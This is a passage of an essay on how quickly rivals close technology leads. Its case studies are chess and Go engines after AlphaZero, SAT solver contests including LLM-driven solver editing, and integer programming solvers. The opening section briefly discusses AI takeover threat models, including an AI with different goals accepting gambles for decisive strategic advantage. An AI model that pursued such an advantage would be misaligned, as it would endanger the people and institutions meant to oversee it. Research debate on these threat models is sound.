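The fission bomb also shows that a long lead in a very powerful technology need not result in domination. Readers argued about this case in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One thought the US could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. A third recalled Bostrom's point that governments avoid such gambles, whereas an AI with different goals might accept them.

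Christiano objected in the same discussion that a leader would need an enormous jump in productivity to gain a decisive advantage. A project with a $1 billion budget that became 10,000 times as productive would produce about $10 trillion a year, which he called a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and he thought others might seize its assets. He agreed that a very fast and unexpected change could give one project a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

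In 2008, Yudkowsky described how such a change might happen. He imagined several countries running computer emulations of human researchers at 10,000 times human speed. One country finds a way to make its researchers think 50% faster, 50 minutes before the others do. Those 50 minutes are nearly a year for the emulated researchers, so the leading country's researchers get almost half a year of extra work done, and might use it to find more improvements of the same size. Yudkowsky added that the lead would not grow much if the countries traded their improvements, or if most of each country's progress came from outside.

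The scenario is extreme, but less extreme versions also compare the lag with the speed of progress. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough if progress ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. These arguments can hold even if rivals are fast, because a developer could match every breakthrough within three months and still lose if the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

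### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree on five points:

1. How fast rivals match a method once its owner has described it. People who expect short leads think a competent team needs months. Their opponents reply that a description leaves out know-how, and that a rival may lack the compute to use it.

2. How fast rivals match a result when its owner withholds the method. On the short-lead view, rivals have read the same papers and can work out the rest once they know that something is possible. On the other view, they may search in the wrong place for years.

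3. Whether followers depend on the leader's outputs. If they catch up by training on answers from the leader's model, the leader can slow them by restricting access, and their speed says little about how fast they could have found the method themselves.

4. Whether secrecy lengthens leads. Sernau, who wrote the Google memo, thought secrecy was futile. Aschenbrenner thought a well-guarded secret could be worth more than a much larger cluster. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the project that made them even if nobody tried to hide them.

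5. Whether faster progress makes short leads decisive. Christiano expects strong rivals to be close behind the leader, and to be able to resist it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that even a close rival may be too late if AI improves quickly enough.

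## Chess and Go engines after AlphaZero

Chess and Go offer the best-documented test of how fast rivals match a method once its owner has described it, because programs can play one another thousands of times, testers publish the results, and many developers release their code. Testers rate programs on the Elo scale, where a player 100 points ahead should score about 64% in a match, and a player 200 points ahead about 76%.

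### Rybka and its copies

Before 2017 the leading chess engines all looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. They scored the resulting positions with a handwritten formula based on pieces, king safety, control of squares and other factors. In March 2004 Fabien Letouzey released Fruit, an engine with an efficient search and a simple scoring formula, along with its source code. It came second in the World Computer Chess Championship the following year.

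Vasik Rajlich released his engine Rybka in December 2005 and kept the code closed. That month he said he had gone through the code of the engine Fruit "forwards and backwards and took many things". In 2006 Rybka was rated 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) identifies this as the first time a program's rating passed the highest human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2,851. A year earlier, the top program on the list was rated 2,808 on the same hardware.

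Rybka's rivals were slow to close the gap. Early in 2008 the volunteer testers at CCRL found Rybka more than 120 points ahead of Fritz, Shredder and Zappa on a single processor. In August CCRL (2008) reported a 200-point lead for the new Rybka 3 in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position.

Rivals seem to have caught up with Rybka by decompiling it. A closed chess engine runs on its buyers' computers, so a patient programmer can turn its machine code back into readable code. In May 2007, 17 months after the first Rybka, a program called Strelka appeared and gave identical analysis in many positions. Rybka's developer, Vasik Rajlich, called it a copy, while Strelka's developer said it came from Fruit. In May 2009, nine months after Rybka 3, anonymous programmers published the code of an engine called IPPOLIT. Rajlich said it was a decompiled Rybka, which they denied.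 Robert Houdart then built Houdini partly on IPPOLIT and released it in May 2010. The chess software company ChessBase (2017) also traces several later engines to decompiled Rybka code. By mid-2011 Houdini had overtaken Rybka, according to The Week in Chess' *Rybka banned by International Games Federation*.

Rybka's lead therefore lasted about five years. Developers working on their own engines were still far behind after two years, while the anonymous programmers, if Rajlich was right about them, needed nine months. But Rybka also drew on other people's work. In June 2011 the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) ruled 5–0 that Rajlich had plagiarised two other engines, Fruit and Crafty. *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011), by the association's president, explains that tournament rules required entrants to name anyone whose code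 they had borrowed, which Rajlich had not done. The association annulled Rybka's four world titles from 2007 to 2010, demanded the prize money back and banned Rajlich for life.

The ruling remains contested. *Controversy over Rybka's disqualification and ban (UPDATE)*, by Doggers, reports that a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London argued in a 31-page article that the findings were misleading and the punishment disproportionate. *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, an academic account of the affair by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues, isn't an independent review because Levy helped write it. In 2015 the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, gave the ICGA a warning over how it had handled the case. The argument was mostly about the difference between copying code and copying ideas, but in either case the strongest closed engine of its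 time drew heavily on an open one.

### How AlphaZero works

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero. Unlike traditional chess engines, it didn't use a hand-written formula for evaluating positions or alpha-beta search. It adapted the method of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind had described in October, to play chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

AlphaZero has three parts. The first is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, plus a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) that predicts the result of the game.

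The second part is Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network to decide which lines to examine. Each step of the search, called a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position it hasn't seen before. The network scores that position, and the search adds the score to the running average of every move on the path. At each point along the way, the search picks the move with the highest value of

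*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the move's average score so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *n* is the number that chose this move, and *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1.5. One move has an average score of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is about 0.19. Another has an average score of 0.05, a probability of 0.2 and only 10 visits. Its total is about 0.32, so the search tries it next. As a move's visits increase, the second term shrinks and the total depends mostly on the average score. After the search, AlphaZero usually plays the move with the most visits.

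The third part is training by self-play. The network starts with random parameters, and AlphaZero plays against itself using the search. Training on positions from these games moves the network's predicted result closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to the share of visits that the search gave each move. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. The improved network then makes later searches better.

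DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs) to generate AlphaZero's training games. AlphaZero passed the chess engine Stockfish four hours into its nine-hour training. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that the method works across games, but a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. DeepMind published the method but not the trained networks, so anyone who wanted an AlphaZero for chess had to repeat the training.

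### How far ahead AlphaZero was

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8, winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said the result meant little. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish couldn't use the time management its developers had put a lot of work into. The Stockfish version was a year old, and it ran on 64 processor threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions. ChessBase added that Stockfish had played without its usual opening book or endgame tables, and that DeepMind had published only ten of the games. Romstad also called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because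 AlphaZero ran on chips that nobody outside Google could buy.

DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours each per game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it did at TCEC. It also had 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame tables, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

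To turn this into an Elo difference, count a win as one point and a draw as half. AlphaZero scored 155 + 419.5 = 574.5 points out of 1,000, or 0.5745 per game. On the Elo scale, a player who is *D* points stronger has an expected score *S* of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). Solving for *D* gives

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52

With 1,000 games, luck could shift this Elo margin by about eight points either way. The same formula gives 100 points for the 2017 match, so the change in conditions, which may have made the match fairer, roughly halved the margin.

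AlphaZero's 52-point Elo lead over Stockfish 8 was small for computer chess. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by an average of 54 points a year between 1984 and 2020, partly because of faster hardware, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead. But the Elo gap understates its superiority because strong engines draw most of their games. AlphaZero won 96% of the games that had a winner. It also stayed ahead when Stockfish had ten times as much thinking time, and Pete reports that Stockfish outscored it only with 30 times as much.

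The match still doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the compute. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs as well as 44 processor cores, and Stockfish couldn't use TPUs. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero would look a thousand times more efficient if measured by positions examined, but counting arithmetic operations would give a different result. Nobody outside DeepMind has been able to run AlphaZero.

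### Leela Chess Zero

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced an open copy of AlphaZero on 9 January 2018, five weeks after DeepMind's preprint. He called it Leela Chess Zero because it started from Leela Zero, an existing project to copy AlphaGo Zero.

The main obstacle was compute. DeepMind's self-play took 5,000 TPUs for nine hours, or about five years of work for one TPU, and Silver and colleagues compare the speed of one of these TPUs to that of a high-end graphics card. Linscott spread the work over volunteers, whose computers download the latest network, have it play against itself and upload the games. A central server then uses the games to train the next network.

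Linscott told Albert Silver in an April interview (*Leela Chess Zero*, 2018) that the volunteers had played 8.2 million games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero. Their network was half as deep and half as wide as DeepMind's, with about an eighth as many parameters. He put Leela's rating between 2,600 and 2,800 and Stockfish's at around 3,300. In Silver's own tests, Leela solved only 41 of 100 easy tactical puzzles, while a weak conventional engine solved 94. Leela then beat that engine 10–0.

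Linscott also said the preprint omitted extra layers that the move-suggesting part of the network needed to work for chess. "The paper doesn't really reveal all the little details," he said, so his team wasn't sure how closely it had followed AlphaZero. The team had also lost time to serious bugs in its training. DeepMind published more of the details, including pseudocode, with its full paper in December 2018, and Leela's developers adopted several of them.

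Leela first entered TCEC in April 2018 and finished last in the lowest division. It won one of its 28 games, and only because its opponent crashed. In February 2019 it won the TCEC Cup, its first major title, and lost the championship final to Stockfish by one point. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page records the finals up to April 2020, and the table adds the next one.

| TCEC final | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Score | Leela's lead over Stockfish in Elo |
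|---|---|---|---|
| Season 14, February 2019 | 9, 81, 10 | 49.5–50.5 | −3 |
| Season 15, May 2019 | 14, 79, 7 | 53.5–46.5 | +24 |
| Season 17, April 2020 | 17, 71, 12 | 52.5–47.5 | +17 |
| Season 18, July 2020 | 16, 61, 23 | 46.5–53.5 | −24 |

Luck can easily move the result of a 100-game match by 30 Elo points or more, so none of these finals proves that one engine was better. They do show that the two were close from early 2019 onwards, about a year after one of them started out hundreds of Elo points behind.

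Leela took somewhere between nine and 18 months to match AlphaZero. In *Leela Chess Zero*, an amateur history, BugMeLater dates Leela's arrival at AlphaZero's strength to September 2018, nine months after the preprint, but nobody could test that directly. Leela drew level with the reigning champion after 14 months and beat it in a championship final after nearly 18. DeepMind stopped developing AlphaZero for chess, so the volunteers only had to reach its 2017 strength. They would have needed longer to catch up if DeepMind had kept going.

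### Go after AlphaGo Zero

Copying the Go program was harder because it took far more compute. AlphaZero needed 13 days of self-play on the same 5,000 chips to learn Go, about 35 times as long as for chess. Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the code for Leela Zero in October 2017, within a week of the AlphaGo Zero paper. He estimated that a home computer would need about 1,700 years to reproduce DeepMind's network, so he too turned to volunteers.

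In May 2018, less than seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Facebook released the code and trained network of its own reimplementation, ELF OpenGo. Facebook trained the network for two weeks on about 2,000 graphics chips. ELF OpenGo won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and 198 of 200 against the volunteer-run Leela Zero. Because the network was public, Leela Zero's volunteers could use it immediately, and they added its games to their training data.

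In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, reported that his program KataGo had surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. KataGo had trained for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo.

KataGo kept the AlphaZero method but learned more from each game. AlphaZero learns only who won, a single signal for a game of a few hundred moves. KataGo also learns to predict the final margin and which player will own each of the 361 points on the board, so the network gets much more precise feedback on which parts of a position went well. KataGo also varies the length of its searches. Most moves get a short search, so games finish quickly and provide many results to learn from. Only a few moves get the long search that produces good examples of which move to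 choose.

Wu did this 16 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. By then, an outsider with modest hardware could train a superhuman Go program in less than three weeks, and Wu's code was open. These savings in computing power explain how amateurs caught up in a game that had seemed to need a data centre. The savings depend on a fast, exact simulator, which Go allows because a computer can play out a game in seconds. No outside team has matched the full strength of AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, which played far more complex video games.

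### A small network for an ordinary processor

While Leela's volunteers were copying DeepMind, a different idea was spreading among shogi programmers. In April 2018 Yu Nasu published a paper in Japanese on what he called an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE (the initials are reversed). He wanted a network that could replace the hand-written formula without slowing down alpha-beta search.

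AlphaZero's network has millions of parameters, which makes it too slow for an alpha-beta engine that scores tens of millions of positions a second. Nasu's design takes advantage of the fact that neighbouring positions in the search are almost identical.

In the version that Stockfish later adopted, the network has about 41,000 inputs for each side. Each input stands for one combination of that side's king square, another piece and that piece's square. An input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 otherwise, so at most 30 are on at any time. The first layer holds a column of 256 numbers for each input, and its output is the sum of the columns whose inputs are on. Calculating that sum from scratch means adding up to 30 columns, or 7,680 numbers. But when a knight moves, only one input switches off and one switches on, so the engine subtracts one column and adds another, which takes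 512 operations. It needs a full recalculation only when the king moves, and then only for that king's side.

The remaining layers have only 32 numbers each and use small whole numbers instead of decimals. An ordinary processor can handle dozens of these numbers in a single instruction. A graphics card is efficient when it scores many positions together, which suits Monte Carlo tree search better than alpha-beta, where the score of one position determines which one to look at next. NNUE therefore let engines keep using alpha-beta on ordinary processors.

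Hisayori Noda adapted Nasu's network to Stockfish, and the Stockfish team merged it into the official version in August 2020. In a test of 60,000 fast games against the version without the network, the version with it won 24,193 and lost 8,543, for a score of 0.630, or a gain of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 longer games on eight threads, it gained 89. A change to Stockfish usually gains only a few points, and both gains were nearly twice AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish 8. A later post on the Leela Chess Zero project's blog described "initial bugs and ridicule" and said that almost all the top engines had an NNUE by 2021.

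The method took 27 months to get from Nasu's paper to Stockfish, even though shogi programmers were using it openly and had published their code. Shogi and chess engines have much the same structure, and many Stockfish developers are experts in this area, but they had probably not been looking at Japanese shogi papers. Publication alone didn't make the method spread quickly, and the delay was longer than the one between AlphaZero's preprint and Leela's first championship.

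### How much of the catch-up was imitation

Leela caught up by replicating AlphaZero, but Stockfish caught up without copying it. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change on volunteers' computers with Fishtest, which Linscott built. The new version plays the old one in thousands of games, and the team keeps the change only if the results are statistically convincing. A typical successful change is a slightly better rule for when to stop searching a line, or a better value for one of the numbers in the formula.

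These small gains add up. On the Swedish list, which kept the same hardware from 2017 to 2020, the top program's rating rose from 3,406 at the end of 2017 to 3,529 two years later. That 123-point rise is more than twice AlphaZero's margin, although the 2017 leader was a different program, Komodo, and the list didn't test every engine each year. The 2019 leader, Stockfish 10, used a hand-written formula.

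The TCEC finals support the same conclusion. Stockfish drew level with Leela in February 2019 and beat it in July 2020, both times without a neural network. If Leela was about as strong as AlphaZero by February 2019, Stockfish had matched AlphaZero in about 14 months through ordinary development.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, nobody has measured Leela against AlphaZero, and TCEC later ran Stockfish on far more processor threads than DeepMind had given it, 176 in the 2020 final that Leela won. Second, DeepMind's tests cast doubt on how much the small gains helped against AlphaZero. AlphaZero played a second match against the newest Stockfish of January 2018, which had more than a year of extra development, and Pete reports almost the same result as against Stockfish 8. Improvements that help an engine beat its older versions may do less against an opponent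 that plays differently.

After 2020, Stockfish's progress did depend on neural networks, but NNUE was not a copy of AlphaZero. Nasu's network doesn't suggest moves, works with alpha-beta search, and learned at first from positions that a conventional engine had scored. It grew out of more than a decade of Japanese work on tuning shogi formulas automatically. AlphaZero may have made chess programmers more willing to try a network, but the idea that gave Stockfish its 93 points came from computer shogi.

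Leela's contribution is easier to trace. In early 2021 the two teams announced that they would "join forces" on open-source engines and open data. The network in Stockfish 14, released that July, was trained on billions of positions that Leela had scored and billions that Stockfish had scored. This was distillation, in which a small, fast network is trained on the output of a large, slow one, and Leela's team cooperated fully. Part of AlphaZero's method therefore did reach Stockfish, through Leela, a copy of AlphaZero.

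The Stockfish team estimated that version 14 was at least 400 Elo points stronger than version 7, released in early 2016. The first NNUE network accounts for 93 of those points, and Leela's data and better network designs account for some of the rest. Most of the gain came from ordinary small improvements, as Hanson would have predicted. But the largest single steps came from two ideas, AlphaZero's and Nasu's, each worth about a year or more of normal progress.

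### The rankings up to 2026

Stockfish has won every main event at TCEC and at Chess.com's computer championship since the second half of 2020. Its developers released version 19 in September 2026, and CCRL rates it at about 3,650, the highest of any engine that runs on an ordinary processor.

The Swedish list, by contrast, ranked Leela, running on a consumer graphics card, first at the end of 2022 and again in 2023, when its testers stopped updating it. Leela's final rating was 3,586, only a few points above Stockfish 13, a version from early 2021 that newer releases had long since overtaken.

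Leela has also moved away from AlphaZero's design. Since 2022 its networks have been transformers, the architecture behind language models, instead of the image-recognition type DeepMind used. BugMeLater writes that the team experimented with transformers from 2019 to 2021 with little success. Google researchers had published the architecture in June 2017, six months before AlphaZero, so Leela's developers took about five years to make a public method work for chess.

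## Solvers with open code and solvers with closed code

Rybka led computer chess for about five years with closed code, and lost its lead after other programmers apparently decompiled it. Solvers allow a wider comparison of open and closed code. University researchers write most of the best SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be made true, and publish the source code. SAT teams rarely stay first for more than two years. The fastest integer programming solvers, which plan things like crew schedules, come from companies that keep the code secret, and they have remained several times faster than the open ones. The two fields also differ in funding, staff and test problems, so openness may not be the main cause of the difference.

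### Clause learning on a small formula

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for errors in chip designs and software. Trying every combination is infeasible, because even 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins several literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, and a solution must make at least one literal in every clause true. This formula has five variables and five clauses:

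1. not *a*, or not *d*, or *e*
2. not *c*, or *d*
3. not *d*, or not *e*
4. *a* or *b*
5. *b* or *c*

Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and guesses again. Suppose it guesses that *a* is true, then *b*, then *c*. The first two guesses force nothing. Once *c* is true, clause 2 forces *d* to be true, because its other literal is false. Clause 1 then forces *e* to be true. Now both literals in clause 3 are false, so the guesses have led to a contradiction.

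The solver traces the contradiction back to *a* and *d*. Clause 3 failed because *d* and *e* were both true, and *e* was true because *a* and *d* were, so *a* and *d* can never both be true. The solver adds this as a new clause, "not *a*, or not *d*". It then returns to its guess about *a*, dropping its guess about *b* as well as *c*, because *b* played no part in the contradiction. With *a* still true, the new clause makes *d* false, clause 2 makes *c* false, and clause 5 makes *b* true. Every clause now holds, whichever value *e* takes.

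A solver that learned nothing could later try *a* true and *b* false, and clause 5 would force *c* to be true, leading through the same chain to the same contradiction. On hard formulas, solvers learn millions of clauses this way. If a formula has no solution, the solver eventually reaches a contradiction that depends on no guesses, and its list of learned clauses is a proof that a separate program can check.

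### Techniques that made clause learning faster

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this kind of clause learning in the 1990s with the solver GRASP. In 2001 a Princeton team published Chaff, which sped up the approach in two ways. Solvers spend most of their time looking for clauses that force a variable, and a clause does so only when all but one of its literals are false. Chaff therefore watches just two literals in each clause and rechecks the clause only when one of them becomes false. Chaff also gives each variable a score that rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause and fades with time. It guesses next on the variable with the highest score.

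Learned clauses pile up and slow the solver down, so it has to delete most of them. Glucose, which Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon released in 2009, scores each clause by how many different guesses its literals depend on. In "not *a*, or not *d*", the value of *a* came from the first guess and the value of *d* followed from the third, so the clause scores two. Low-scoring clauses tend to be useful again, so Glucose deletes high-scoring ones first.

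In 2016 a group at the University of Waterloo released MapleSAT, a solver that learns which variable to guess next. It estimates how often each variable, while it had a value, has recently helped to produce a learned clause, and it guesses a value for the variable with the highest estimate. The group treated the choice as a "bandit" problem, in which a gambler must find out which slot machine pays best while playing them.

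Other solvers pause the search now and then to simplify the list of clauses. In the example, the solver can delete clause 1, because anything that satisfies the learned clause, "not *a*, or not *d*", also satisfies clause 1. Armin Biere's PrecoSAT did this kind of simplification during search in 2009, and he took it further in Lingeling, CaDiCaL and Kissat.

### Rules that encourage copying

Researchers have held a SAT contest every year since 2002. The organisers run all the solvers on the same few hundred problems, usually with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, and now rank them by total running time, counting an unsolved problem as twice the limit. The rules of SAT-Race (2006) let developers enter a program without its source code. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2014) required the source code and a short description of the solver.

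The 2026 requirements go further. Entrants may build on other people's code without asking if the licence allows it, but in most tracks they may not simply run several groups' solvers side by side, so they have to change something to compete. Each team in the main track contributes 20 new test problems, which everyone can use afterwards.

In 2009 the SAT Competition introduced a track for small modifications of MiniSat, a short open solver by Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson. The 2026 contest had a similar track for CaDiCaL. When everyone starts from the same program, the results show how much each change helps, and rivals can see exactly which lines to copy.

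### How quickly the techniques spread

*The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) collects the winners of two decades of contests and records which solver introduced each technique. The table uses that history and the solvers' ancestry to estimate when most of the leading solvers had each technique. Each date could be off by a year.

| Technique | First prominent solver | In most leading solvers by | Contest years |
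|---|---|---|---|
| Watched literals and activity scores | Chaff, 2001 | 2002 | 1 |
| Clause-quality scores | Glucose, 2009 | 2011 | 2 |
| Learned branching | MapleSAT, 2016 | 2017 | 1 |
| Simplification during search | PrecoSAT, 2009 | 2017 | 8 |

Glucose's scores spread quickly partly because they take only a few lines of code. Audemard and Simon had built Glucose on MiniSat, and many rivals had built their own solvers on it too, so they could copy the change almost directly. Simplification during search affects nearly every part of a solver, so developers working from MiniSat had to write much of it themselves. They also had less reason to hurry, because Glucose won in 2011 and 2012 without it.

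Learned branching spread within a year, but winning solvers later relied on it less. The winners of 2017, 2018 and 2019 came from three different teams, all of which built on the MapleSAT family. Kissat won in 2020 without the technique. The 2021 winner brought back a related rule from the Waterloo group, as one of two rules it switches between.

No team has won the main contest more than twice in a row. The MiniSat team won in 2005 and 2006, the Glucose team in 2011 and 2012, and Biere, with Lingeling, in 2013 and 2014. Former leaders can fall well behind. When a new version of Glucose returned in 2022, one of its developers wrote in LaBRI's *Most recent news* (2022) that Glucose was no longer among the top solvers.

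### What a large step was worth

Biere and colleagues reran the old winners on identical machines, which removes the effect of faster hardware. On the 400 problems of the 2022 contest, GRASP (1997) solved 7, Chaff 47, MiniSat (2006) 147 and the 2021 winner 284. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

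Sakallah argued in 2023 that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. Biere and colleagues offered their results as a reply, but both sides may be partly right. Performance nearly doubled between the 2006 and 2021 winners, mostly through a series of modest improvements of the kind Hanson expected.

One of the larger steps came in 2020, when Kissat won. On the 2022 problems, the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237, the 2019 winner solved 245, and Kissat solved 276. That was a gain of 31 in one year, after a gain of eight over the previous three years. The 2021 winner, which another team built on Kissat, solved 284. Rivals took one year to match a step worth several years at the earlier pace, but they had Kissat's code. The step also looks much smaller on older problems. Of the 300 from 2011, Kissat solved 242 and the 2019 winner solved 235.

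The same thing happened after 2024, when a new Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track. The runners-up were far behind even though they descended from earlier versions of Kissat (University of Freiburg, *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, 2024). The next year, the Kissat team entered essentially the same solver and worked on CaDiCaL instead (Biere, Faller and colleagues, *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). Kissat came second, solving 321 of the 400 problems, while the winner, a modified Kissat from another team, solved 327 (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). Of the 22 solvers on the main chart in those results, 14 had Kissat or CaDiCaL in their names.

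All seven main-track winners from 2020 to 2026 used one of Biere's two solvers, but his team won only in 2020 and 2024. The 2026 winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds variables a formula treats alike and adds clauses so that the solver doesn't try equivalent combinations. That year the contest's organisers gave Biere a special award for open-source solvers that "have formed the basis of many SAT Competition winners" (University of Freiburg, *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*, 2026).

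Closed code didn't protect BerkMin's lead for long. BerkMin, the 2003 winner, was released without source code. In Biere and colleagues' tests, it solved 77 of the problems from the 2022 competition, more than twice as many as the 2004 winner, but the 2005 winner solved 148. BerkMin's method was only partly secret, though, because its authors had published a paper on it.

Open code doesn't guarantee a short lead either. MallobSat, an open solver from Karlsruhe that runs on many machines at once, scored best in the contest's cloud track every time it was held from 2020, according to *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025) by SAtRes, the group that develops it. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), also by SAtRes, reports that MallobSat was the only qualified entrant on 800 processor cores in 2026. Few teams can afford to test a solver at that scale, so its long lead may be due mostly to a lack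 of rivals. In the 32-core track, where more teams compete, it solved 300 problems in 2026 and the runner-up solved 282.

### Language models that modify solvers

Open code also gives language models something to improve. Yiwen Sun and colleagues built AutoSAT, which has language models rewrite the rules a solver uses to make choices. It beat MiniSat and its tuned versions on 12 of 19 problem sets, but it beat Kissat on only four. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) applied a similar approach to a more complex solver.

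A group at NVIDIA claimed a much larger success the same year with SATLUTION, which lets language models edit a whole solver (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*). The group gave it the code of five solvers from the 2024 contest. In each round, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote it. A checking program tested the new solver on 115 easy formulas, and on harder ones it checked every solution and every proof that no solution existed. SATLUTION ran the solvers that passed on all 400 of the 2024 contest problems, using 800 machines, and gave the results to the models for the next round.

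After 70 rounds, Yu and colleagues tested the best solvers on the 2025 contest problems, which the models had not used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, while the official winner solved 334 and Kissat 331. The process took weeks and cost less than $20,000, of which about $1,900 was for the language models. The official results came out in August 2025 and the paper in September, so on these figures a team with limited knowledge of SAT solving beat the new champion within about a month.

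Several things weaken the claim. Yu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, on their own machines, where the official winner solved seven more problems than it had in the contest. They wrote the checking program and the initial rules by hand, and when they left out the rules, seven of 20 rounds failed and eight made the solver much worse. Full automation often failed, so people stepped in to fix crashes and wrong answers, and in later rounds they told the models which ideas to pursue. Many of the changes combined techniques that researchers had already published. Because more than 10,000 lines changed, Yu and colleagues couldn't measure what each change contributed.

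The human help SATLUTION received matters less for how long leads last than what it started with. It began with five strong programs that anyone could read, and it could check every answer automatically. Where both conditions hold, a follower may now need only weeks and a modest budget. Language models have also become much stronger since 2025, so later systems would probably need less help. For 2026, the SAT Competition created separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned. Under the rules in its *Competition Tracks*, those solvers can't win the regular prizes, so the list of regular winners won't show how fast this kind of copying has become.

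### What an integer programming solver does

Mixed-integer programming solvers look for the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a firm makes *x* units of one product, at a profit of 5 each, and *y* units of another, at a profit of 4 each. Machine time limits 6*x* + 4*y* to at most 24, and materials limit *x* + 2*y* to at most 6. If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be *x* = 3 and *y* = 1.5, for a profit of 21.

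Since nobody can make half a unit, the solver splits the problem into *y* ≤ 1 and *y* ≥ 2. With *y* ≥ 2, the profit can't exceed 18. With *y* ≤ 1, it can reach about 20.7, but only with *x* = 3⅓, so the solver splits again. The highest profit is then 19 with *x* ≤ 3 and 20 with *x* ≥ 4. Because 20 is more than 18, the solver doesn't need to search *y* ≥ 2 any further, and the best plan is four units of the first product and none of the second.

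Real problems can have a million variables, and the number of splits can grow enormously. Solvers save time by shrinking the problem before they start, adding constraints that rule out fractional answers, finding good whole-number plans early, and choosing carefully where to split. Many of these techniques have been in textbooks for decades, but making them work together takes a lot of code.

### The gap between commercial and open solvers

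Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has compared optimisation software since the 1990s. His main integer programming test uses 240 public problems, each with a two-hour time limit. He adds ten seconds to each time, takes the geometric mean and subtracts ten, so that differences of a fraction of a second on easy problems hardly count. The table combines two sets of results from his talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), which he extended in March 2026.

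| Solver | Code | Average time, 2023 | Solved, 2023 | Average time, after October 2025 | Solved, after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Closed | 81.5 s | 227 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| COPT | Closed | 126 s | 212 | 101 s | 219 |
| HiGHS | Open | 720 s | 159 | 743 s | 162 |
| SCIP | Open | 888 s | 137 | 1,003 s | 136 |

In 2023 HiGHS took about nine times as long as Gurobi, and SCIP about 11 times. Over two years, HiGHS went from 5.7 to 7.4 times slower than COPT, and SCIP from 7 to 9.9 times slower. Mittelmann changed computers between the tests and shuffled the rows and columns of the problems differently, so small changes mean little. Still, the open solvers didn't gain on COPT.

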